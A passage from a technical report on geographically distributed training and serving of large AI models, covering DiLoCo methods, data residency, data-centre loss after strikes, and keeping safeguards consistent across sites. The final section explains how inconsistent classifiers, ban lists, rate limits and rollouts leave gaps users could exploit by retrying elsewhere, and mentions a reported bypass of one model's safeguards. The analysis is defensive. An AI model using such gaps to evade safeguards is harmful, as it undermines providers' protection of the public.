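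A learner that has been away for a long time rejoins by copying the current weights from a healthy learner, while the others keep training.

Google justifies the design of Decoupled DiLoCo with its own analogue of the CAP theorem. In this version, consistency means that every chip works from the same synchronised weights, availability means that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means that training continues when the network is slow or unstable. Decoupled DiLoCo gives up some consistency to gain the other two.

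This is only an analogy, because the original theorem is about answers that are either right or wrong, such as whether a site serves somebody whom headquarters has banned. A replica that has missed an update is just somewhat further from the other replicas, and the next fragments it receives will bring it back. A developer can therefore reduce agreement between replicas gradually and measure the effect on benchmark scores, which the operator of a ban list cannot do.

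### What Google measured and what it simulated

Google's main results mix real training runs with simulations, sometimes within a single experiment.

| Result | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth that keeps chips computing 95% of the time | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulated |
| Goodput with 1.2 million chips | 58% | 88% | Simulated |
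| Average text score | 69.7 | 69.8 | Real training, simulated failures |
| Average vision score | 59.4 | 58.6 | Real training, simulated failures |
| Speed of a 12-billion-weight model over four US regions | Over 10 to 20 times slower | About the same as at one site | Real |

The bandwidth figures are for a model with 5 billion weights, eight data centres and one-second steps. Some of the gap comes from compression, since Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbps rather than 0.84 if it sent 16 bits per weight. Longer steps reduce the bandwidth both methods need. With five-second steps, data parallelism needs 40 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo with compression needs 0.17. The ratio stays above 200, but 40 Gbps is a small link for a company laying its own fibre.

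To simulate failures, Google assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. The researchers used a program to generate a timetable of such failures and applied it to real training runs on the order of a thousand chips, shrinking the batch whenever a scheduled failure removed chips.

| Learners, with 1.2 million simulated chips | Goodput | System uptime |
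|---|---|---|
| 1, unable to continue without broken chips | 27% | 27% |
| 1, able to continue without them | 58% | 59% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 82% | 99% |
| 8 | 88% | 100% |
| 16 | 93% | 100% |

System uptime is the share of time in which at least some part of the system is training. With eight learners, uptime rounds to 100%, although 12% of the computing time is still lost. Google's rule of thumb is that M learners have the same goodput as one learner with 1/M as many chips. In the simulation, eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips have a goodput of 88%, the same as one learner with 150,000.

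The general-audience announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27% for data parallelism, but the 27% is for a system that has to stop whenever a chip breaks. Google's own frontier runs can already drop the broken part and continue, so 58% is the fairer comparison. The advantage also depends on the cluster being very large and fragile. With 150,000 simulated chips, the figures are 98% and 88%, and the real training run of Gemini 2.5 reached about 93%.

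The benchmark scores in the first table come from a model of 5 billion weights that Google trained on a trillion tokens. The scores are close enough to call equal, and Google found similar results for ordinary models of up to 9 billion weights and for small mixture-of-experts models. The results were more mixed after Google trained the 5-billion-weight models further to make them useful as assistants. Without simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6 on a test of knowledge, against 21.4 for the conventional model, but 35.4 against 23.8 on school mathematics. Differences of that size in both directions suggest that the tests are noisy at this scale.

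The run over four US regions is the best evidence about distance. Google trained a model of 12 billion weights with three learners in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Douillard gives the bandwidth between the regions as 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Sending a full gradient of this model at those speeds would take between 38 and 96 seconds (this report's calculation), so lockstep training was unusably slow. Google's researchers call the comparison with lockstep training "somewhat contrived", because a developer who planned a lockstep run would arrange for more bandwidth. The comparison with a single site is more informative. Spreading the learners across the country made almost no difference to the speed, since each exchange fitted within one training step.

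Google has not yet shown that the method works for a frontier model. Its 12-billion-weight run shows that distance need not slow training, and its quality comparisons cover models of up to 9 billion weights, but frontier models are far larger.

Google's reasons for this work have more to do with hardware than with geography. Besides surviving failures, Decoupled DiLoCo can use older chips and spare capacity that is available for only a few hours. Google tested a day-and-night cycle in which a run with four learners could borrow up to twelve more for part of the training. The extra learners cut training time to 62% of the original. Conventional data parallelism cut it only to 80%, because it had to stop and copy the weights to each new learner. A developer with idle chips in several countries would have the same reason to use them, even if it had not planned a cross-border run.

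### What each extra site costs

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic study of how DiLoCo's quality depends on the number of replicas. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with an exchange every 30 steps. At each size, they trained every method on the same amount of text and tuned its settings separately. The table shows how much higher DiLoCo's loss, a measure of prediction error, was than that of data parallelism.

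| Size of model | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million weights | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion weights | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model gets bigger. It disappears with two replicas and 2.4 billion weights. Charles and colleagues report that DiLoCo also beat data parallelism at 4 and 10 billion weights, as they had predicted from the smaller models.

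A 1% higher loss matters because even small improvements in loss take a lot of extra computing power. Epoch AI estimates from this study that a developer using eight replicas needs 1.5 times as much computing power as with one to get the same result. The estimate looks somewhat high for the larger models. This report's own interpolation between the conventional models of 1.3 and 2.4 billion weights gives a factor of about 1.25 for eight replicas at the larger size. Epoch AI also extends its trend to 10,000 replicas and gets a factor of 6, though it calls this a naive extrapolation.

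Averaging causes part of the trouble. Google found that the changes from different learners are almost at right angles to one another. When M changes of equal size are at right angles, their average is smaller than each of them by a factor of the square root of M, so with 16 learners the update shrinks to a quarter of the size of each change. Google fixes this by averaging the sizes and directions separately and then multiplying the results, which keeps the update at full size. In a 16-learner test with a model of 2 billion weights, using this method for everything except the embedding layer raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6.

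*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy, called IsoLoCo. The averaged update to a layer is a matrix, which a standard decomposition splits into directions, each with a strength. A few strong directions usually dominate. IsoLoCo gives every direction the same strength, the mean of the original strengths. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the dominant directions.

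Horoi and colleagues tested the method on far more workers than earlier studies had used. For a model of 178 million weights, DiLoCo's loss was 2.4% higher than data parallelism's with 8 workers and 16.5% higher with 128. IsoLoCo reduced these gaps to 0.3% and 9.7%. Charles and colleagues found a similar gap of 2.3% for DiLoCo with 8 workers, using a model of almost the same size and different data. IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo was smaller at a billion weights, the largest size Horoi and colleagues tried.

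Google tried the merging technique behind IsoLoCo and found that it did worse than both plain averaging and Google's own method. But Horoi and colleagues found that the same technique beat plain averaging even before they added momentum to it. The results may differ because Google merges one fragment at almost every step, while Horoi and colleagues merge the whole model every 30 steps, but neither group has tested this explanation.

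The penalty for using many replicas matters less to a frontier developer than these figures suggest. A company would train a very large model across a handful of large sites, or perhaps 23 as in Epoch AI's example. In the experiments, DiLoCo does best with large models and few replicas. The penalty mainly affects volunteer projects, which need hundreds or thousands of small contributors to gather much computing power.

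Longer intervals between exchanges can also reduce quality. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion weights with eight workers on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, was 17.5 for lockstep training, 18.7 with an exchange every 100 steps, 22.7 with one every 500 and 28.2 with one every 1,000. The decline in quality at 500 steps was much larger than the original DiLoCo experiments suggested. However, the run lasted only about 19,000 steps, so an interval of 1,000 allowed just 19 exchanges. In the same study, the longest interval did little harm to a model of 160 million weights and noticeably more to one of 600 million. Larger models may thus tolerate more replicas but not longer intervals, which would limit how much bandwidth a developer can save.

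On slow links, workers also lose significant time waiting at each exchange. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at the startup Pluralis Research propose a method for workers with home-grade connections. It averages all the workers' weights in the background while the next round is already running. To keep the weights from drifting too far apart, it can add a brief exchange between random pairs of workers, which they do have to wait for.

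| Method, with an exchange every 100 steps | Perplexity after 30 billion tokens | Chips busy at 0.1 Gbps (simulated) | Chips busy at 0.2 Gbps (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Background averaging only | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| Background averaging and pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that training on a trillion tokens at 0.2 Gbps would take 16 weeks with background averaging alone, against 29 weeks with DiLoCo. The model would be a little worse for the same amount of text.

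Kopyshevskiy and colleagues try to avoid that compromise. Their method, LACCO, alternates between two sets of weights, so the sites train on one set while exchanging updates for the other. All replicas receive the same update, and no update is stale. The researchers report lower loss than earlier methods with full overlap, on models of up to 500 million weights and with up to 16 workers. LACCO doesn't handle slow or broken sites, so it solves a different problem from Decoupled DiLoCo, but the researchers think the two could be combined.

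### Reinforcement learning with slightly old weights

Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread over distance, since remote sites can generate the attempts and send back text. In the simplest arrangement, however, they have to take turns with the training site. They generate a group of attempts with the latest weights, then sit idle while the training site compares the scores within the group, updates the weights and sends out the new version.

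Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes the wait by letting the generating sites keep producing attempts with older weights until newer ones arrive. These weights are typically two to five updates behind, according to Epoch AI. The training site has to run each attempt through the current weights before training on it, which adds some computation.

The traffic is very uneven. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, so a thousand attempts come to 40 megabytes. The weights of a model with 32 billion weights come to 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 1,600 times as much, and every generating site needs its own copy. Over a connection of 1 Gbps, that copy takes about eight and a half minutes to arrive. If the training site updates the weights every three minutes and the attempts may lag by five updates, each generating site has 15 minutes to fetch a new version, and the connection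 is fast enough. (These figures are the report's own illustration.)

Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI had found by the end of that year. More than 800 nodes generated attempts for training QwQ-32B, an existing open model. Prime Intellect discarded every group of attempts that all received the same score, because equal scores don't indicate which attempt was better. Each update therefore required more attempts. The nodes that generated them used about four times as much computing power as the nodes that did the training, and needed only an internet connection and a current copy of the weights.

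Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a single site. Epoch AI takes the run's success as a sign that larger decentralised runs are possible, because the training was also asynchronous. But the choice of a single site also suggests that a developer who can get enough chips in one place still prefers to train there.

This arrangement weakens the developer's control over the model, which can be easy to overlook because the sites exchange little data. Each site that generates attempts must hold a complete and nearly current copy of the model, unless the developer splits the model between sites. DiLoCo has the same requirement. A developer that rents chips in another country to generate attempts therefore sends its newest weights there repeatedly throughout the run.

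### What has crossed a border

Volunteers and startups have gone furthest in training over the public internet. INTELLECT-1, also from Prime Intellect, is a model with 10 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens with DiLoCo. Its contributors trained separately for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes exchanging their changes at 8 bits per weight. They were computing about 84% of the time, without the overlap that Streaming DiLoCo adds. Training over the internet evidently did not ruin the model, since Epoch AI estimates its general ability at about the level of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a Chinese model from around the same time that used similar training compute.

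Covenant-72B is a much larger attempt, with 72 billion weights. Its developer, Covenant AI, combines DiLoCo with a form of compression in which each participant sends only some of its changes and saves the rest for later rounds. The run was still under way in December 2025, and a paper about it followed in 2026. At the end of 2025, the network used for the run was the largest active one Epoch AI could find, but it had about one three-hundredth of the effective computing power of Microsoft's Atlanta site.

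Runs like these can easily cross borders, since a contributor needs only suitable chips and an internet connection. Epoch AI's account shows that pretraining works over the public internet, but it does not list the countries where the contributors' machines were, so it does not show how much of the training took place across borders.

There is less evidence from frontier developers. Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of one country, but the model was far from the frontier. The lockstep runs described above, from NVIDIA's test to GPT-4.5, also include no documented frontier pretraining run across a national border.

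Such a run may still have taken place by December 2026, because companies rarely publish where they train. With infrequent synchronisation, a foreign site would not need the conspicuous new fibre that a lockstep run requires. A few gigabits per second between existing data centres would look like ordinary business traffic. Observers could still see the data centre, but they could not tell from its connection that it was taking part in a training run abroad.

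## Serving one model from many countries

A model's weights don't change once training is finished, so any site with a copy can answer a request by itself, and the provider can choose the site and country separately for each request.

### The path of one request

A question from a customer in Paris first reaches an endpoint, the internet address of a service in a particular region. A program there checks the customer's account and usage limits, and a router picks a site with available chips. In many services, a classifier screens the text before the main model processes it.

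The model then processes the whole prompt in one forward pass. In each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the attention mechanism uses to draw on earlier tokens when processing later ones. The serving program stores the keys and values in the chips' memory, in what is called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

After that, the model writes its reply one token at a time. Each token takes another forward pass, which is short because the cache covers everything except the latest token. The site sends the tokens to the customer as they appear. A second classifier may check the reply as the model writes it, and the service adds an entry to its usage log.

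For a follow-up question, the application normally sends the whole conversation again. If the request reaches a site that still has the earlier conversation cached, the model only has to process the new words. Providers charge separately for caching. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, lists cache writes and cache reads as separately priced items in its customer guide *Data residency*.

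The cache is much bigger than the text of the conversation. In this report's own illustrative example, a model has 80 layers and 1,024 numbers in each key and each value, so one token takes up 80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 330 kilobytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is then about 400 kilobytes of text but 33 gigabytes of cache, which would take 26 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. It is usually easier to send the text to the new site and rebuild the cache there, though this takes some extra computing. The cache is therefore a good reason to keep a conversation at one site, but the conversation can still move.

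### Why each site gets the whole model

A developer could put half of a model's layers in Paris and the other half in Virginia, so that neither site held a complete copy. Serving the model this way would be very slow, because the two places are about 6,000 kilometres apart and a signal takes 30 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, or 60 for a round trip.

With a full replica in Virginia, those 60 milliseconds delay a reply to the customer in Paris only once, because the replica generates every token on one site and streams them back. If the model is split between Paris and Virginia, the delay recurs for every token. The Paris site sends its intermediate result to Virginia, which computes the remaining layers and picks the token. That token has to return to Paris before work on the next one can start.

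| This report's own arithmetic | Full replica 6,000 km away | Layers split between two sites 6,000 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips for a 300-token reply | 1 | 300 |
| Delay due to distance | 0.06 s | 18 s |
| Highest speed of one stream | Not limited by distance | Below 17 tokens per second |
| Total time if the chips need 20 ms per token | About 6 s | About 24 s |

Nearly all the delay is travel time, because the intermediate result for one token is only about 16 kilobytes in a model that represents each token by 8,192 numbers. Laying more fibre would therefore not help. Lockstep training across an ocean, by contrast, can tolerate the latency but needs enormous bandwidth.

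The limit applies to each stream, not to the whole system. While one customer's token is crossing the ocean, the chips can work on other customers' requests. A developer can also raise the limit by having a small model guess several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass. If three tokens per pass are right, the limit rises to 50 tokens per second. A split model could also handle work that isn't urgent, such as the batch jobs Microsoft processes at half price with a 24-hour target. But for chat, or for an agent that works through hundreds of steps in a row, a provider has strong reason to keep complete replicas.

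A provider doesn't need a replica in every country where it has customers, because a delay of 60 milliseconds is hard to notice in a reply that takes six seconds. One site can therefore serve several continents.

### What providers promise about location

For large models, finding available chips matters more than shortening the distance to the user by a few thousand kilometres. Websites, by contrast, have long sent each visitor to the nearest server. The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models from many developers on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, the routing takes account of user traffic, demand and resource use, but AWS does not promise to use the nearest site.

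Customers can limit where their requests go. A "region" here is a cloud company's group of data centres in one area, such as London.

| Where a request may run | AWS, in Bedrock | Microsoft, in Foundry | Anthropic, on its own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere the provider offers | Global | Global | "global", the default |
| Within one large area | Geographic, such as US, EU or Asia-Pacific | Data zone, US or EU | "us" only |
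| Within one region | In-Region | Standard or Regional Provisioned | Not offered |

The geographic and global options began as a way to absorb unplanned bursts of traffic by using chips in other regions, which is how AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) presents them. They have since become the cheaper options. AWS charges about 10% less for global routing than for geographic routing, and Anthropic charges 10% more for requests that must stay in the United States. Microsoft also releases new models to global deployments first. A customer with no legal reason to restrict location will therefore tend to let its requests cross borders.

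As of May 2026, Microsoft's EU zone included Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members, and the company reserves the right to add regions without notice. Microsoft has apparently changed its promise about single regions. Under its mid-2026 guide, Standard deployments process data in the region where the customer deploys the model. A later version, quoted by the Japanese site Timewell, allows processing to move between regions of the same "geography" and adds an Asia-Pacific zone.

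Some customers need all processing to stay in a single region rather than within a larger area. AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes an American organisation that wanted its engineers to use Anthropic's programming tool. Its compliance team wanted prompts, replies and all intermediate processing to stay in the London region, so calling the model from London was not enough. AWS went back to an older interface because the newest endpoint had a limitation.

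An endpoint's address does not reliably indicate where the chips are. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft offers Claude from Sweden only as "Global Standard", at least for the models hosted on Azure, its cloud. A customer gets a European address, but the request may run in the United States.

A promise about storage is different again. Data residency can mean that the provider keeps stored data in a certain place, that it processes data there, or both. The three American companies above let customers control these separately, and so does OpenAI, which offers some business customers of ChatGPT "inference residency" in addition to local storage. The two can point in opposite directions:

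- A customer in the UAE who uses Claude through AWS's global routing keeps its logs and stored settings in the UAE, while the model may process its prompts in any of AWS's commercial regions. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models* explains this arrangement.
- A customer who buys directly from Anthropic can only choose the United States for storage, but by default the model may run anywhere.

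The first arrangement would satisfy a law that requires local storage, but not one that requires local processing. Even a strict processing rule may leave gaps. For example, Anthropic warns that its US-only setting doesn't affect connected services such as Slack or Google Drive, which may process the same data elsewhere.

Customers can find out afterwards where a request ran, because Anthropic returns the location with each reply and AWS records the region in a log. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that Bedrock checks permission for the global model under the region name "unspecified", whatever the real destination. A company rule that forbids calls to a named region therefore doesn't affect that check, and an administrator who wants to block global routing in advance has to deny "unspecified" explicitly.

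### Several clouds and several operators

A developer can also serve the same model through competing clouds. This brings in more customers and makes the developer less dependent on one chip supplier, but changes who runs the model.

| Service | Whose cloud | Who operates the model service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google |
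| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Google | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft |

The first three rows follow Anthropic's division between platforms it manages and platforms its partners operate. The Foundry row is less certain, because InfoQ bases it on an engineer's LinkedIn comment. He expected the arrangement to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise", since companies there find it easier to approve models that Microsoft operates itself.

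In all five cases, the cloud company runs the machines, supplying power and replacing broken chips. The operator of the model service installs new versions and decides which accounts may use them. On Google Cloud, a customer can change the model service's operator by choosing a different product, though requests may still go to the same kind of building in the same country. A site can therefore have two companies as operators, which matters for keeping safeguards consistent and for government orders about access.

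Different clouds also have different chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out NVIDIA's GPUs, and Amazon and Google also offer chips they design themselves. The developer can load the same weights onto all of these chips, but needs different low-level software for each type, and the results may not match exactly.

Because of rounding, two sites with identical weights can answer the same question differently, even when the program always picks the most likely token. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and ends at 100 again after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they do billions of such sums in different orders. The differences rarely matter unless two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. In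 that case, a tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice.

### When a site is lost

On 1 March 2026, soon after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. AWS confirmed that two in the UAE "were directly struck" and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility.

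AWS divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power, cooling and network connections. Iranian drone strikes crippled two of the UAE region's three zones. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* explains that this design can cope with losing one zone but not with a coordinated attack on several.

Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces AWS's updates from the first days. The strikes caused structural damage and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage in some places. Rented servers, file storage, databases and monitoring tools failed or became unreliable. The third UAE zone kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two zones.

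Bedrock is not on AWS's list of affected services, but the list is incomplete. AWS announced on 24 February, five days before the strikes, that Claude was available there through global routing. The strikes are weak evidence about what happens when a provider loses a replica of a frontier model, because those requests could run in other parts of the world and nothing in AWS's account indicates that the damaged buildings held a replica.

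Global routing also offered limited protection. AWS had advertised it to Gulf customers for its resilience, and it does help when a region runs short of chips. But a request still enters through the customer's own region, and the logs stay there too. CloudWatch, the AWS tool that holds many of those logs, was among the services that failed. Microsoft similarly warns that an outage in the primary region of a global or data zone deployment affects all traffic first routed there. To keep working, a customer needs a second endpoint in another region and an application that can switch to it.

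When a site fails, finding enough free chips elsewhere is harder than replacing the model, because copies of the weights exist at other sites, which can rebuild a lost KV cache from the text. If a provider serves from five equal sites that are each 85% busy, losing one leaves the other four with 106% of the load they can handle (this report's calculation). To absorb the loss, the provider would have to keep every site at or below 80%, which is expensive because it leaves AI chips idle. Otherwise, some customers have to wait or use a smaller model.

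The customers' own data were much harder to move. On 2 March, AWS advised customers to restore from backups in a healthy zone or another region, and it soon recommended moving workloads out of the Middle East. Most customers in Bahrain left before April, when a second zone failed and the whole region became unavailable. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status report from a database company, says that workloads still in Bahrain can no longer migrate to another region, and that backup and restore don't work either.

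In September, AWS gave up on restoring access to its Bahrain region and one of its UAE zones. The company said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). Customers can no longer access anything they stored only in those places. But most had already resumed operations in other regions, according to AWS's statement in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

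A nearby backup site can fail for the same reason as the original. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that the software company spent 2 March moving a service from the UAE to the two healthy zones in Bahrain. Bahrain had already lost one zone that day and lost another the following month. To protect against a war, the backup site has to be far away, usually in another country.

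The law may not allow the move. The UAE and other Gulf states usually have strict rules about keeping customer data in the country. After the strikes, the UAE's central bank temporarily allowed banks to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Semafor knew of no similar step elsewhere in the Gulf at the time. Unlock Blockchain, a regional news site, describes the permission as an exception, and says the central bank reviews each request individually and hasn't approved any foreign country in advance.

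So a UAE bank could lawfully move its workloads abroad if it had the regulator's permission and its data were still accessible. The permission applied to banks, and other organisations would have to check their own regulators' rules and their contracts. AWS suggested American, European and Asia-Pacific regions, and told customers to choose according to how much delay they could accept and where their rules allowed the data to go. If a customer's rules require processing in one country, failing over to another would break them, however many replicas the provider has there.

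## Keeping safeguards the same at every site

A provider that can route a request to any of several sites has to keep safeguards the same at all of them, because the site with the weakest safeguards limits the protection of the whole service. A user blocked at one site can try again and may reach another with an older classifier or an incomplete ban list.

### What has to agree

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, illustrate how much of this protection is separate from the weights. Both products use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 is open to the public because it has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to approved partners. A site that ran Fable 5 without its safeguards would be offering the public something close to Mythos 5.

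| What must agree | Does it travel with the weights? | What a site needs from headquarters | Effect of being out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, with its trained refusals | Yes | A new copy at each release | Users get an older model with older refusals |
| System instructions, the text that a provider puts before every conversation | No | New text after each change | The model follows the old instructions |
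| Classifiers and their thresholds | No | A new program or number after each change | The site blocks by the old rule |
| Account bans | No | Each ban, as soon as possible | The site serves banned users |
| Rate limits | No | A running count of each account's use elsewhere | A user can exceed the limit |
| Usage logs | No | A link for sending entries | Monitoring misses recent activity |

A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. If one site blocks above 0.5 and another above 0.7, only the first blocks a request that scores 0.6, even though both run the same classifier. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless and calls this a "safety margin". It made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. A site with an outdated threshold might still block the clearly dangerous requests, but with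 a smaller safety margin.

Classifiers and system instructions are stored at the site, so they keep working without a link to headquarters and need one only to be updated. The site can store log entries and send them later, but until then nobody at headquarters can check them for patterns.

Bans and rate limits depend much more on the link between sites. If an account is limited to 100 requests an hour but five sites each keep their own count, it can send 500. The developer could instead allow 20 requests at each site, which needs no communication, but a customer who always reaches the same site would get only a fifth of what they paid for.

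### Failing open or closed

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second, split equally across five sites, and one site loses its link to headquarters for 10 minutes just before receiving a new blocking rule. Users can still reach the site, so it gets 200 requests a second, or 120,000 during the cut. It answers them all under the old rule if it fails open, and refuses them all if it fails closed.

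The better choice depends mainly on how many of those requests the new rule would have blocked and how much harm answering them could do. If the rule would have blocked 1 request in 10,000, failing open lets 12 bad requests through, while failing closed turns away 119,988 legitimate ones. Failing closed is then worthwhile only if one bad answer does more harm than about 10,000 unnecessary refusals. That is implausible for a ban on a spammer but quite plausible for a rule against helping with biological weapons, so a developer has good reason to treat the two differently.

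The share of bad requests may also rise while a site is disconnected, if people who want to misuse the model know that the site fails open. If it fails closed, anyone can shut down its service by cutting the link.

The provider can avoid the choice by sending the isolated site's users to the other four, if those have enough spare chips.

Providers already fail closed in some simpler situations. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's service can retry it on a less capable model. If that model is overloaded, the service returns the refusal, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a customer has to allow log storage before it can use Fable 5, and AWS's *Data retention* says this setting applies to one region at a time. A customer who forgets to set it in Frankfurt can't use Fable 5 there, so the mistake leaves no gap in the monitoring.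 These situations are simpler than a network cut because the program has all the information it needs to apply the rule.

### Permissions that expire

A developer can limit how long a disconnected site keeps using old rules by giving it a lease, which is permission to serve requests only until a set time. Headquarters keeps extending the lease while the link works. If the lease in the invented case has three minutes left when the link fails, the site answers 36,000 requests under the old rule and refuses the other 84,000.

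Leases also let headquarters know when a ban has taken effect everywhere, even if a site never replies, which it couldn't know by just sending out the ban. Suppose leases last three minutes and headquarters renews them only for sites that have confirmed the latest ban list. Three minutes after headquarters stops renewing the others, every site has either received the ban or stopped serving. In practice, headquarters should wait slightly longer, since a site whose clock runs 1% slow will stop almost two seconds late. It also has to trust that each site's software obeys the deadline, unless it can check cryptographically what the site runs.

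The main drawback is that all the sites depend on the renewal service. If that service fails for 10 minutes, all five sites stop after three minutes, and users lose up to 420,000 requests even though every model and classifier is working. A developer can make this less likely by running several renewal servers in different places, but must then keep them consistent with one another. Permissions that last longer reduce the risk of an unnecessary shutdown, but let a disconnected site use old rules for longer.

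### Rolling out a safeguard, and taking it back

Developers often run different versions at different sites on purpose. In a staged rollout, engineers first release a new version to a small "canary" group and watch for problems before extending it. This is a sensible way to release most software, but a new safeguard doesn't protect people the rollout hasn't reached yet.

A careful rollout can leave many more requests under an old rule than a network failure does. Suppose the service with 1,000 requests a second applies a new classifier to 1% of its traffic for an hour, 10% for the next hour and 50% for a third, before extending it to all traffic. During those three hours, it handles about 8.6 million requests under the old rule, some 70 times as many as the isolated site would answer during its 10-minute network cut.

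Skipping the stages carries its own risk. If the new classifier wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests and nobody notices for an hour, a full release turns away about 180,000 requests, compared with 1,800 at the 1% stage. For an urgent fix, a developer may reasonably accept more false alarms and shorten the stages.

In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks, while a US export-control order kept the model offline. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the order ended, Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". A developer loses business by keeping a cloud closed until the new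 classifier is ready there, but this prevents anyone from using the model with the old safeguards in the meantime.

Routine updates can also reach platforms at different times while the model stays online. Anthropic changed Fable's biology classifier on its own service on 6 August 2026, with the cloud platforms "to follow", according to its notice *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The notice still had that wording after a revision in September or later, though Anthropic may not have updated that line. The notice doesn't specify whether the new classifier is stricter or more lenient, but in either case the same question about a virus could for a time have been answered on one platform and refused on another.

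The delayed group included Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic itself operates in Amazon's cloud, so outside operators can't be the only cause of the delay. But they do add to it. According to AWS, new models reach Claude Platform on AWS the day Anthropic releases them, but reach Bedrock on Amazon's schedule. Anthropic notes that cloud partners also set their own retirement dates, so an old version can stay in service on one platform after another has retired it.

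If a new version is faulty, the developer can roll it back, which is quick when every site has kept the previous version. Rolling back a safeguard reopens whatever gap it closed, so the developer has to decide whether the fault is worse than the gap. It also has to roll back only the faulty part, because restoring all of yesterday's settings to remove a bad classifier would also delete every ban issued since. Rollbacks also increase the number of combinations of model, classifier and chip in use. Two model versions, two classifier versions and three types of chip make 12 combinations, and the developer may have tested only a few of them.

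### When identical weights behave differently

Faults in the serving software can make sites with the same weights and safeguards differ far more than rounding does. Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Cause | Requests affected | From start to fix |
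|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | The router sent short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for conversations of a million tokens | 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, apparently on Anthropic's own service; up to 0.18% on Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Google Cloud | 30 days, from 5 August to 4 September; another two weeks to reach every platform |
| Corrupted text | A wrong setting on TPU servers made unsuitable tokens likely | Share not given; Anthropic's own service only | 8 days, from 25 August to 2 September |
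| Missing tokens | New code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for TPUs | Share not given; Anthropic's own service only | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 and 18 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected more people than one would expect from the percentages. The router tended to send follow-up questions to the same server, so anyone sent to the wrong type of server usually stayed there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

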